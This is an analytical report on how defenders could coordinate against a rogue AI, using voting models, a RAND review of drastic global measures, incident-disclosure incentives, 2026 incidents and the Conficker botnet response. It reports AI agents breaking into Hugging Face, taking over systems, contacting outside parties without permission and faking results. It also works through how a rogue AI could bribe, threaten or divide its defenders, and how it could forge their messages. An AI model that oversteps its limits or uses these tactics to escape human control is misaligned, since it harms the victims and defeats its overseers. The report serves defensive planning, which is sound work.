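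Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can pool their evidence, follow an existing law or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each can consider how a vote would probably go, or what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If a step is as likely to be harmful as useful, and its value varies about as much as the members' errors in estimating it, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

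Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where waiting worked. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. Defenders facing a rogue AI wouldn't have months, so they would need to know in advance who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that only a few may be able to take a step, while millions suffer its effects. They also ask whether a country that won't abide by the result of a vote should take part in it.

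One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember these dissenters' successes better than their failures. They concede that more conformity could do harm where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

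Such pressures are strong among defenders, because whoever acts bears the cost and may be sued. The case for conformity is therefore weak for steps that a defender can reverse and whose cost falls mostly on that defender, such as disconnecting its own servers, but much stronger for steps that damage other people's property or can't be undone. Even a vote offers less protection than the table suggests if a rogue AI has planted the same false evidence everywhere, because the model assumes that members' errors are independent.

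### Who would suffer from a drastic response

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It considers them only for an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

| Measure | Intended effect | Who would bear the harm | Main doubts |
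|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids that the AI needs | People in every country below, through the loss of power and communications | Buildings may shield the computers, and another nuclear power may retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can't spread or work together | Anyone who relies on banks, traffic control, emergency services or industry that uses it | The network has many routes and owners, and existing copies would survive |
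| Releasing specialised AI tools | The tools take computing power from the rogue AI or delete its copies | Owners of the machines they enter, and possibly everyone if people lose control of them | Safeguards may leave the tools too weak to win |

Vermeer judged the AI tools more likely to work than the other measures, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power, but he considered them highly speculative. He concluded that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable and told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

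Self-interest could make a government more willing to use such measures than the well-meaning members in Bostrom and colleagues' model are. Suppose a measure does 100 units of damage worldwide, 20 of them in the country that takes it, and prevents 60 units of harm, 30 of them in that country. On balance, the world is 40 units worse off, but the country is 10 units better off. Its government ignores the damage to other countries, much as a free-riding defender ignores the good it could do for others.

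The measures would also be harder for one country to carry out alone than they seem. Vermeer warns that nuclear explosions above other countries' territory would look to their governments exactly like the start of a nuclear attack unless someone had explained them convincingly. Many of the companies that carry internet traffic are outside the United States. Shutting down the internet would also take away the means people need to organise the removal of the remaining copies.

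Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting power to a single data centre, so his pessimism doesn't apply to them. He thinks planning with partners beforehand could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible. These would do less damage to bystanders, but they again raise the question of whose data centre loses power.

### Buying off the defenders one at a time

The disagreements described so far mostly arise without the AI's encouragement. A rogue AI could also try to divide the defenders by offering money or useful discoveries to those who stayed out of the fight, or by threatening those who joined it. Human conquerors have often done this. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs.

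Such deals can be very cheap. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, imagine a monopolist with 100 customers and a rival that must serve at least 15 of them to survive. If 86 customers sign an agreement to buy only from the monopolist, the rival stays away and prices stay high. All the customers would be better off if they all refused. But a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and will do so for a tiny payment.

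They write about competition between firms, and applying their work to a rogue AI is only an illustration. Suppose any three of five defenders can stop the AI, and stopping it is worth 10 to each of the five. To keep the example simple, joining the defence costs nothing. The AI offers each defender 0.1 to stay out. The table shows what one defender gets, depending on how many of the other four refuse the offer and join.

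| | None or one of the others refuses | Two refuse | Three or four refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Accept 10.1 if exactly two others refuse, and 0.1 otherwise | 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

A defender loses by accepting the AI's payment of 0.1 only when exactly two others refuse, because its own choice then decides whether the defence happens. If each of the five expects the others to accept, all five accept, and the AI prevents a defence worth 50 by paying 0.5 in total.

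Confidence that the others will refuse is of limited help. A defender who thinks each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of refusing sees only a 5 per cent chance that its own choice will decide the outcome, so it would accept any offer above about 0.5. It would demand the most, 3.75, if it thought each of the others equally likely to refuse or accept.

The conditional offer in the last row is even worse for the defenders. It always pays 0.1 more than refusing, so a defender that cares only about its own payoff accepts it whatever it expects the others to do. When all five accept, none is pivotal, so the AI again owes only 0.5. Economists have studied offers like this as a way to bribe a committee.

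The AI could also make different offers to different defenders. If it promised three of them slightly more than 10 each, they would accept whatever the others did, and the remaining two couldn't mount a defence. This would cost the AI about 30, still much less than the defenders' combined loss. Economists call this strategy "divide and conquer", and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston analysed it in their 2000 work on exclusive contracts. The AI may not even have to pay if the defenders know that it could. Rasmusen and colleagues show that if customers know the monopolist could profitably buy as many signatures as it needs at full price, they all expect it to succeed and sign for nothing.

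Approaching people one at a time can also help whoever is trying to buy them off. In another of Rasmusen and colleagues' examples, a monopolist needs 90 of its 100 customers, each of whom would lose 14 if it succeeded. Compensating 90 of them in full would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the monopoly is worth. The monopolist still succeeds, because the early customers realise that it would find it worthwhile to pay the later ones if necessary. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found experimentally that sellers who approached buyers one after another shut out their rival significantly more often than those who approached them all at once.

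Threats can work in a similar way, and the AI doesn't have to carry them out if everyone gives in. Suppose the AI can attack only one defender, doing 12 units of damage, and threatens whoever joins the defence first. Nobody wants to go first, because the damage would exceed the 10 units they would gain by joining. If three defenders joined at once, each would face a one-in-three chance of being attacked, or an expected loss of 4, so joining would be worthwhile.

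Small offers would fail if any of the five defenders could stop the AI alone. A defender that expected the others to accept would know that its own choice decided whether the AI was stopped, and would want the full 10. The AI would have to offer about 50 in total to keep all five out. It should therefore find it harder to buy off laboratories that could each produce a countermeasure than cloud providers that can cut it off only by acting together.

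### What would make such offers fail

Defenders who can talk to one another have a much better chance of resisting the AI. In the example, three of them need only agree to refuse, and each then has a strong reason to keep the agreement because the defence fails without it. Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily. Landeo and Spier (2009), in an experiment also called *Naked Exclusion*, found that when sellers had to make every buyer the same offer, communication made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. But when buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely if sellers could make them different offers than if the offers had to be the same.

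Defenders would also need a channel on which the AI couldn't read or forge messages. In one of the RAND runs, players expected that an AI that had spread so widely would have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An AI that could forge messages between defenders could make each of them believe that the others had given up.

Publicizing payments might deter companies from accepting them, since few would want their customers to know that they had taken a rogue AI's money, and a government could punish them for it. But visible payments can also help the AI. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) finds that divide and conquer fails if buyers, who correspond to the defenders here, can't see one another's offers and are suitably cautious about what an unexpected offer implies. A secret payment to one defender can't persuade another that resistance is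 hopeless. Defenders would therefore do best to report offers to one another quickly and have a plan for replacing anyone who accepts, so that news of one defection doesn't set off more.

The theory may also not describe events outside a laboratory. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston, acknowledged that the facts of the three US Supreme Court cases most relevant to such contracts don't fit the theory's assumptions, and that the theory still needed other tests. The players in the model care only about their own payoffs, but many executives and officials would refuse to help a rogue AI at any price, and three such people in the right positions would be enough to save the five defenders.

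A rogue AI would have another problem, because no court would enforce its bargains. A defender could take the money and join the defence anyway. The AI could also break its promises, which matters most for the conditional offer. If a defender's acceptance were decisive, the AI would owe it 10.1 after winning, when nobody could make it pay. A promise to leave a company alone afterwards would be no more reliable.

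Defenders' distrust of a rogue AI protects them less if the AI offers a small payment in advance, because a defender who already expects to lose can accept it without believing anything the AI says. Threats can also work with little trust, since an AI that has already wrecked one company's systems has shown other companies what it can do.

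## Warning others about an incident

Defenders can't resist a rogue AI, or tell one another about its offers, until they know it is loose. The first to know will probably be the company that lost control of it, an early victim, or a firm that happens to be watching the right network. Any of them could warn thousands of others with one message, which is easy to send but can have expensive consequences for the sender.

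### Why a company might keep quiet

A warning is close to a pure public good, but the firm that gives it bears most of the resulting harm. Its customers may leave and its shareholders may sue. If the warning is detailed enough to be useful, competitors may also learn from it how the firm's systems work or what its unreleased model can do.

The legal risk is unusually broad when an AI acts on its own. According to The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), such an incident may create liability for the company that developed or deployed the AI, as well as for the victim whose data it exposed. Logs, prompts and messages between agents, which other defenders would most like to see, may all become evidence. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), lawyers suggest running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve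 legal privilege (the right to keep certain communications out of court). This is sensible advice, but it gives clients a reason to share less.

Outside researchers who report a security hole also take a risk, because they may have broken computer-crime law in finding it. The Legal 500 warns that companies discourage good-faith reports when they respond with legal threats. It recommends that companies publish a policy promising not to take legal action against researchers who stay within set limits.

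Suppose, for illustration, that a warning would cost a company $20 million in lost business and legal fees and save each of 50 other firms $2 million. The others would gain $100 million between them. If the company itself gains only $2 million, it does better to say nothing, unless it fears that somebody will find out. Let *k* be the cost of the warning, *s* the company's own benefit from it, *d* the chance that its silence comes to light and *F* what it would then lose. It gives the warning if

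*s* + *dF* > *k*.

With *F* at $60 million, the company warns others if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. An official fine of $1 million for silence would barely lower that threshold.

Only one company may know about an incident, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma any defender could act. That company can't leave the warning to somebody else, which ought to make it more willing to give one. But nobody else can press it to do so, because they don't know there was an incident.

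### Does shared information replace a firm's own work?

Since the late 1990s, the US government has encouraged industries to set up centres where firms share information about cyberattacks. Economists have modelled how this sharing affects the firms' own security spending, which rises in some models and falls in others.

Suppose two firms each study attackers. A firm's payoff is 10 ln(*S*) − *e*, where *e* is what it spends and *S* is its total knowledge, including whatever the other firm shares. As in the four-defender example, a firm stops spending when *S* reaches its stake, which is 10 here, wherever the knowledge came from.

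| | Each firm spends | Each firm knows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 | 13.0 |
| Both share and split the work | 5 | 10 | 18.0 |
| Both share and spend what is best for the pair | 10 | 20 | 20.0 |
| One shares, the other only listens | Sharer 10, listener 0 | Both 10 | Sharer 13.0, listener 23.0 |

Sharing halves each firm's spending but leaves both exactly as well protected as before. The last row shows a bigger problem. A firm that stops sharing while its partner continues raises its payoff from 18.0 to 23.0, so both firms have a reason to join the scheme and contribute nothing.

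Sharing information increases a firm's own effort when it makes that effort more productive. Suppose each unit of effort is worth *p* to a firm and *e* units cost *e*²/2, so the firm supplies *p* units. If *p* is 10 and a good description of the attacker doubles what each hour of searching finds, *p* rises to 20 and the firm doubles its effort. A description of how a rogue AI behaves mostly encourages work in this way, because it is useless to a firm with nobody to search the logs, whereas a finished patch mostly replaces work.

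Every firm gains by warning its rivals if a bad incident at one firm would frighten customers away from the whole industry, but if customers would just switch from the affected firm to its competitors, a firm may prefer to withhold the warning and let a rival suffer an incident.

A sharing scheme can expel members that take information without sharing any, and this may work well for routine information about attackers. Expulsion is a poor punishment in an emergency, because the expelled firm may become the one place where the rogue AI can still run.

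### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to score well on a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published in August show who knew what and when.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
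| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and take it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
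| 6–7 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the affected software about the flaw, then resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI and the software's maker |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | Everyone, though not whose AI it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | No change |
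| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The longest delays were inside OpenAI. A team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but about forty days later the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still hadn't grasped that this was happening or why it mattered. Concerns about reputation and liability can't easily explain this delay, since the warning only had to reach colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

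Hugging Face did much better. It told its users and law enforcement about the attack before it had finished assessing the damage, and advised users to replace their access credentials. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Other victims may have the same problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A victim without that option would have taken longer to produce a useful warning.

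Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could identify the attacker on its own. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Once the two sets of evidence had been compared, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

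Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But the alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the period they examined, so the account of how OpenAI handled those alerts comes from OpenAI.

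### Other incidents in 2026

Hugging Face found its intruder quickly, but other organizations outside OpenAI did not. OpenAI's agents also tried to get information from dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the service that publishes Australia's Medicare statistics. The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* stresses that the governments failed to notice these attempts.

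The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an incident of its own in *Incident Report* (2026). Agents had access to the open internet during 122 runs of a hacking exercise, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

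The table lists the delays. The figures for Australia, Google and the Philadelphia police come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December opinion piece in TechRadar by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The news agency Anadolu reported Anthropic's disclosure about the three organisations in July 2026.

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | AISI noticed on the fourth day, contained the incident within about an hour and published an account a week later |
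| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare service, June | OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Nobody detected it for 72 days |
| Google's Gemini and three companies, May | Google took about four months to confirm the breach |

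AISI's response was the fastest. It found the problem through general security monitoring, since it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and the two worked together to inform the users the agents had approached. AISI is a public body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, so it had less to lose than a company by admitting it had found some.

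These delays don't fit the simplest version of free-riding, in which a company knows about an incident and hides it. Where the record separates the time spent discovering an incident from the time spent deciding whether to tell others, discovery took much longer. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to recognise its own agents, then less than a day to tell Hugging Face. For Australia and Google, the published figures don't show when the company first knew.

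Finding out whether an AI has harmed strangers costs money, and most of the benefit goes to the strangers. A company can therefore spend too little on looking, even if it never decides to keep a secret. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, according to TechRadar, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation. A company that believes its test is sealed off has no obvious reason to search for victims outside it.

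Late warnings are also less useful because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. Australia would have had about six days left to examine its records before they began to disappear, and the four-month delay in Google's case would have been too long.

### How far these cases carry over to a rogue AI

These agents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so none was a self-sustaining rogue AI, and whoever noticed the problem could switch them off. OpenAI stopped the tests on the day it found the link to Hugging Face, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved. If the AI had copied itself to other people's servers, its developer's warning would have mattered far more, because those people would have had to switch it off.

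In 2025, RAND defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Hugging Face agents met the first part of this definition for several days but did not come close to causing a catastrophe. Some experts think the word "rogue" is misleading. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams, argued that people were confusing autonomy with faulty incentives in a task the AI had been given. AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't be sure when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

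The cases are better evidence about the humans than about the AI. Skilled staff at a leading AI company saw signs of trouble and misread them, and a victim and a culprit each had only part of the answer. Neither failure depended on the AI being weak, and a more capable AI would probably make both worse by hiding what it did.

The record can't show how often companies stay silent, because it includes only incidents that somebody disclosed or discovered. Counts vary widely. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A TechRadar contributor counted about 30 accounts that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, put the likely total at more than 80, and estimated that about half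 of the incidents reached an outside party.

It is also unclear how a company would behave if the danger were much greater. It would have more reason to call for help, since the AI might destroy the company too. But it could also face far larger damages in court, and the public reaction would be angrier than the mixed one OpenAI got in July. Some observers praised OpenAI's frankness, but David Krueger, who runs an advocacy group opposed to the race to build more powerful AI, replied, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

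### Legal deadlines

Governments have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice for them suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A US Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

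These rules might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in met each of these conditions. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on actual harm, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. And the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, but the model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release.

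The deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents is never late. Starting them when the incident happens would give companies a reason to look, but a company that found a three-month-old incident would then have a strong reason to hide it. A lighter penalty for companies that report themselves would reduce that temptation, provided the penalty for concealment was heavy. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what an AI company could lose by admitting to a serious incident.

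Even a report filed on time may come too late to help stop a rogue AI. If the AI's copies doubled once a day, their number would grow 8-fold in 72 hours and about 33,000-fold in 15 days. According to Antena 3, Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Politico that reporting times would have to fall dramatically and that governments and AI companies would need data in real time.

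If staff had to report every alert within an hour, they would send out many false alarms, and people would stop reading the reports. One way to avoid this is to ask for a short message immediately, with whatever other defenders need to protect themselves, and a full account later. Hugging Face did roughly this when it advised users to change their credentials while it was still investigating.

### Voluntary sharing

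The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has a mandate to set up secure channels for its members to warn one another. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, the Forum says it shares information about weaknesses in AI models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking. A case like July's, in which the AI was the attacker, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

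The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, and it advises against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. This makes some sense, since companies will tell one another less if every message might bring in a regulator. But firms outside the group, such as Hugging Face's customers or a small cloud provider, may hear nothing as a result. The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

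Three US agencies issued ten recommended practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions during training or testing. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following an executive order, the US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so gets past limits that its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

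Three of the practices concern warnings, as National Law Review describes them:

- A company should tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those the agents only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.
- It should meet its legal duties to report to the government, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA.
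- It should also inform the public where appropriate, as early as is feasible.

Near-misses are a useful addition because a company can describe one without having hurt anybody. They also most closely resemble the alerts that OpenAI's staff saw in June and early July, when a warning would have helped most.

The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If courts used that benchmark, a developer that failed to warn its victims would have to pay for the resulting harm, much as it would under the negligence rule that Varian recommends. This liability could matter more than any fine in SB 53 because the amount would depend on the damage.

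The practices also don't cover some victims. If an outsider tricks an agent into an attack by hiding instructions in the text it reads, the agencies treat the action as instructed and therefore not primarily a control incident. The victim, such as a hospital or bank, would need the warning just as badly. TechRadar's contributor adds that the agencies wrote mainly for companies that train and test agents, although none of the organisations harmed in 2026 was doing so at the time. The contributor advises possible victims to write notification terms into their contracts with AI suppliers and to make themselves easy to contact. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, but the advice takes little effort to follow. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and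 Security Gaps*.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November that NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide, set up a community for sharing lessons, and examine what AI incident reports need to contain.

### Warnings between countries

A company in one country may discover a rogue AI that is already running in ten others. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that companies and governments have no common international record of such incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it gathers them from the news, so it misses any that companies have kept to themselves.

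The same article proposes a short standard record of what task the agent had, what it did beyond that task, how people detected and contained it, whom it affected, and on what conditions the work resumed. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intentions. Victims and authorities could receive technical details left out of the public version, since a full description of an attack can help the next attacker. A shared format would make reports easier to compare, but reluctant companies could still decline to file them.

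The AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could carry a warning faster than a published record. But using it could embarrass either government, as reporting an incident can embarrass a company. The United States might have to tell China, the rival most able to take advantage, that an American firm had lost control of an AI, and perhaps that the AI had got into American networks. Countries that report disease outbreaks take a similar risk, since others may respond by restricting travel and trade.

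A government can warn others only about incidents it knows about, and American developers report control incidents to NIST and the NSA voluntarily. A warning from the US government to China might therefore be delayed because US officials were still waiting to hear from a company that was trying to work out whether the AI was its own.

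## Removing a threat from other people's machines

After people are warned that a rogue AI may be on their machines, somebody still has to remove it. If the AI has spread widely, most of the machines will belong to people who had nothing to do with building it. Some of them won't notice anything wrong, and others may notice but lose little by ignoring it.

Criminals have caused the same problem for decades with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. The owner of a hijacked computer can clean it, but most of the harm falls on people who receive its spam or whose websites it attacks, and they can't clean it themselves. Suppose that cleaning a computer takes an hour that its owner values at £30, and that leaving it infected costs the owner £5 and other people £100. Cleaning it would prevent £105 of harm, but the owner is £25 better off doing nothing.

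### How volunteers contained Conficker

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), infected more than five million machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how defenders responded. It draws on interviews with 15 participants, who also reviewed a draft, so its conclusions largely reflect their views.

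The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. One security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch the following January. The worm used little of a computer's processing power, so owners had few signs that their machines were infected.

Every day, the infected computers all generated the same new list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to control the computers. But researchers who analyzed the program could work out the lists in advance and block the author by registering every address first. Blocking the addresses was therefore a weakest-link good, since missing one could undo the rest of the work.

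The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, had recently tried this against another botnet, Srizbi. It worked for about two weeks, but FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

At first, individual researchers bought Conficker's addresses one at a time. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, which managed .biz addresses. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, to waive its fees, which ICANN did for the first time. Shadowserver, a security foundation, set up a mailing list, and the group's core members met at a conference in Atlanta in early February. Only three companies managed the five address endings that the worm's first version used, which made the job much easier to organise. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every address the worm would use over the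 next ten days.

The worm's author kept adapting.

| Date | The author's move | The defenders' response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Releases a worm that tries 250 addresses a day under five endings | Researchers work out the lists and register some addresses by hand |
| 29 December | Adds three endings, infects USB sticks and disables antivirus programs | Companies and researchers form the group and register all the addresses |
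| 16 February 2009 | Adds a way to update the worm without using the addresses | The group keeps blocking and studies the new version |
| Late February | Prepares to use 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings from 1 April, and lets infected machines update one another | ICANN and the group ask the managers of over 100 national endings for help |
| 7 April | Sends spam software and fake antivirus software to machines with the newest version | Blocking addresses can't stop machines from updating one another |

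In March the defenders mistakenly left a few addresses unregistered, and nearly a million computers received the newer version. On 1 April they blocked all the addresses they needed to, and nothing happened. A week later, the author reached the updated machines through their direct links. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million people bought the fake antivirus program, for $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the sales.

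All but one of the Rendon Group's interviewees called the effort at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. That judgment is fair for the millions of machines with older versions of the worm, because the worm's author never regained control of them. It is harder to know what the author would have done with those machines. The publicity may have scared the author off, and the Rendon Group concedes that the author didn't seem to try as hard as possible.

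### Who stayed out and who paid

The group expected trouble with China, whose cooperation it needed to block addresses ending in .cn. Chinese authorities agreed quickly, and some analysts said the authorities took over addresses that already had owners without checking them first. Sharing data between China and the United States was harder.

A few managers of other national domain endings said that blocking the addresses would break their countries' laws, and some wanted a court order before they would act on an address that somebody already owned. The vast majority helped, but some later stopped blocking the newest version because they found the work expensive or still worried about its legality.

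The US government contributed little beyond funding some research into how the worm worked, and one interviewee described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Law enforcement agencies from several countries joined the mailing lists to follow events but didn't formally contribute. The group grew out of a circle of friends and colleagues, and some researchers stayed away because nobody had invited them, not because they were free-riding.

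No one paid for the effort as a whole. ICANN waived its fees, most registrars charged nothing, and Georgia Tech moved storage from other security projects to hold the group's data. Many members had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. Interviewees thought that a paid staff of no more than four or five would have helped, and a few thought it might have prevented some of the mistakes in March.

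The volunteers wanted to stop the worm, but they could also get good publicity, useful contacts and data about infected computers, which some companies used to sell clean-up services. These private benefits help to explain why competitors joined, much as an ally's own interests can lead it to spend more on a shared defence. The benefits did less to keep people going. Members burned out, and one thought that a separate botnet, Zeus, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

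### Why the machines stayed infected

Interviewees described the attempt to clean the infected computers as an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still had one of its early versions. The group had cut these machines off from the worm's author, but it had to keep blocking addresses indefinitely because the machines were still infected.

Cleaning the infected machines required cooperation from millions of owners, while blocking the addresses the worm used required it from only about a hundred managers of address endings. The worm stopped computers from visiting websites that offered a cure, and an infected USB stick could reinfect a clean machine. The group had no authority over the machines and no organised way to reach the internet providers whose customers owned them. One interviewee pointed out that a company can make money by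 cleaning up one provider's network, but nobody gets paid to clean up the internet as a whole.

Infected machines kept contacting the blocked addresses, and the defenders' servers recorded each attempt. Asghari and colleagues used these records from February 2009 to September 2014 to estimate how quickly the worm disappeared in 62 countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, the number halves about every 18 months and takes almost ten years to fall by 99 per cent. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the worm's author had long since abandoned them.

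In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it could infect. People with infected computers were apparently less likely than average to upgrade, so waiting for them to buy new machines didn't help much.

Asghari and colleagues found that the peak number of infections among users of vulnerable Windows versions was 5.5 times higher in countries with high rates of software piracy than in those with low rates, and 2.2 times higher in countries with less developed information technology than in those with more. Together, the two factors explained 78 per cent of the variation. Microsoft offered security updates even for pirated copies, but their users often turned off automatic updates for fear that one would disable Windows. A country that wants fewer infected machines may therefore gain more from automatic updates than from appeals to owners.

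### Internet providers as a shortcut

An internet provider can see which customers' computers are contacting a blocked address, and can write to those customers or disconnect them. This could save defenders from finding millions of owners themselves. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) tested how much providers could do in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*. They used 63 billion spam messages and connection attempts that reached a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent most spam, so the number of sources gives a rough estimate of the number of infected machines.

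Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of all the sources worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. Adding the next 150 raised the share by only 8 percentage points. The 50 were mostly large, established companies that a government could easily contact. This concentration is useful for tasks where every reduction helps, such as reducing spam, but less so when any surviving copy can spread again, because the remaining machines are scattered very widely. According to Senki's online archive *Conficker Working Group*, more than 12,000 networks have infected machines on a typical day.

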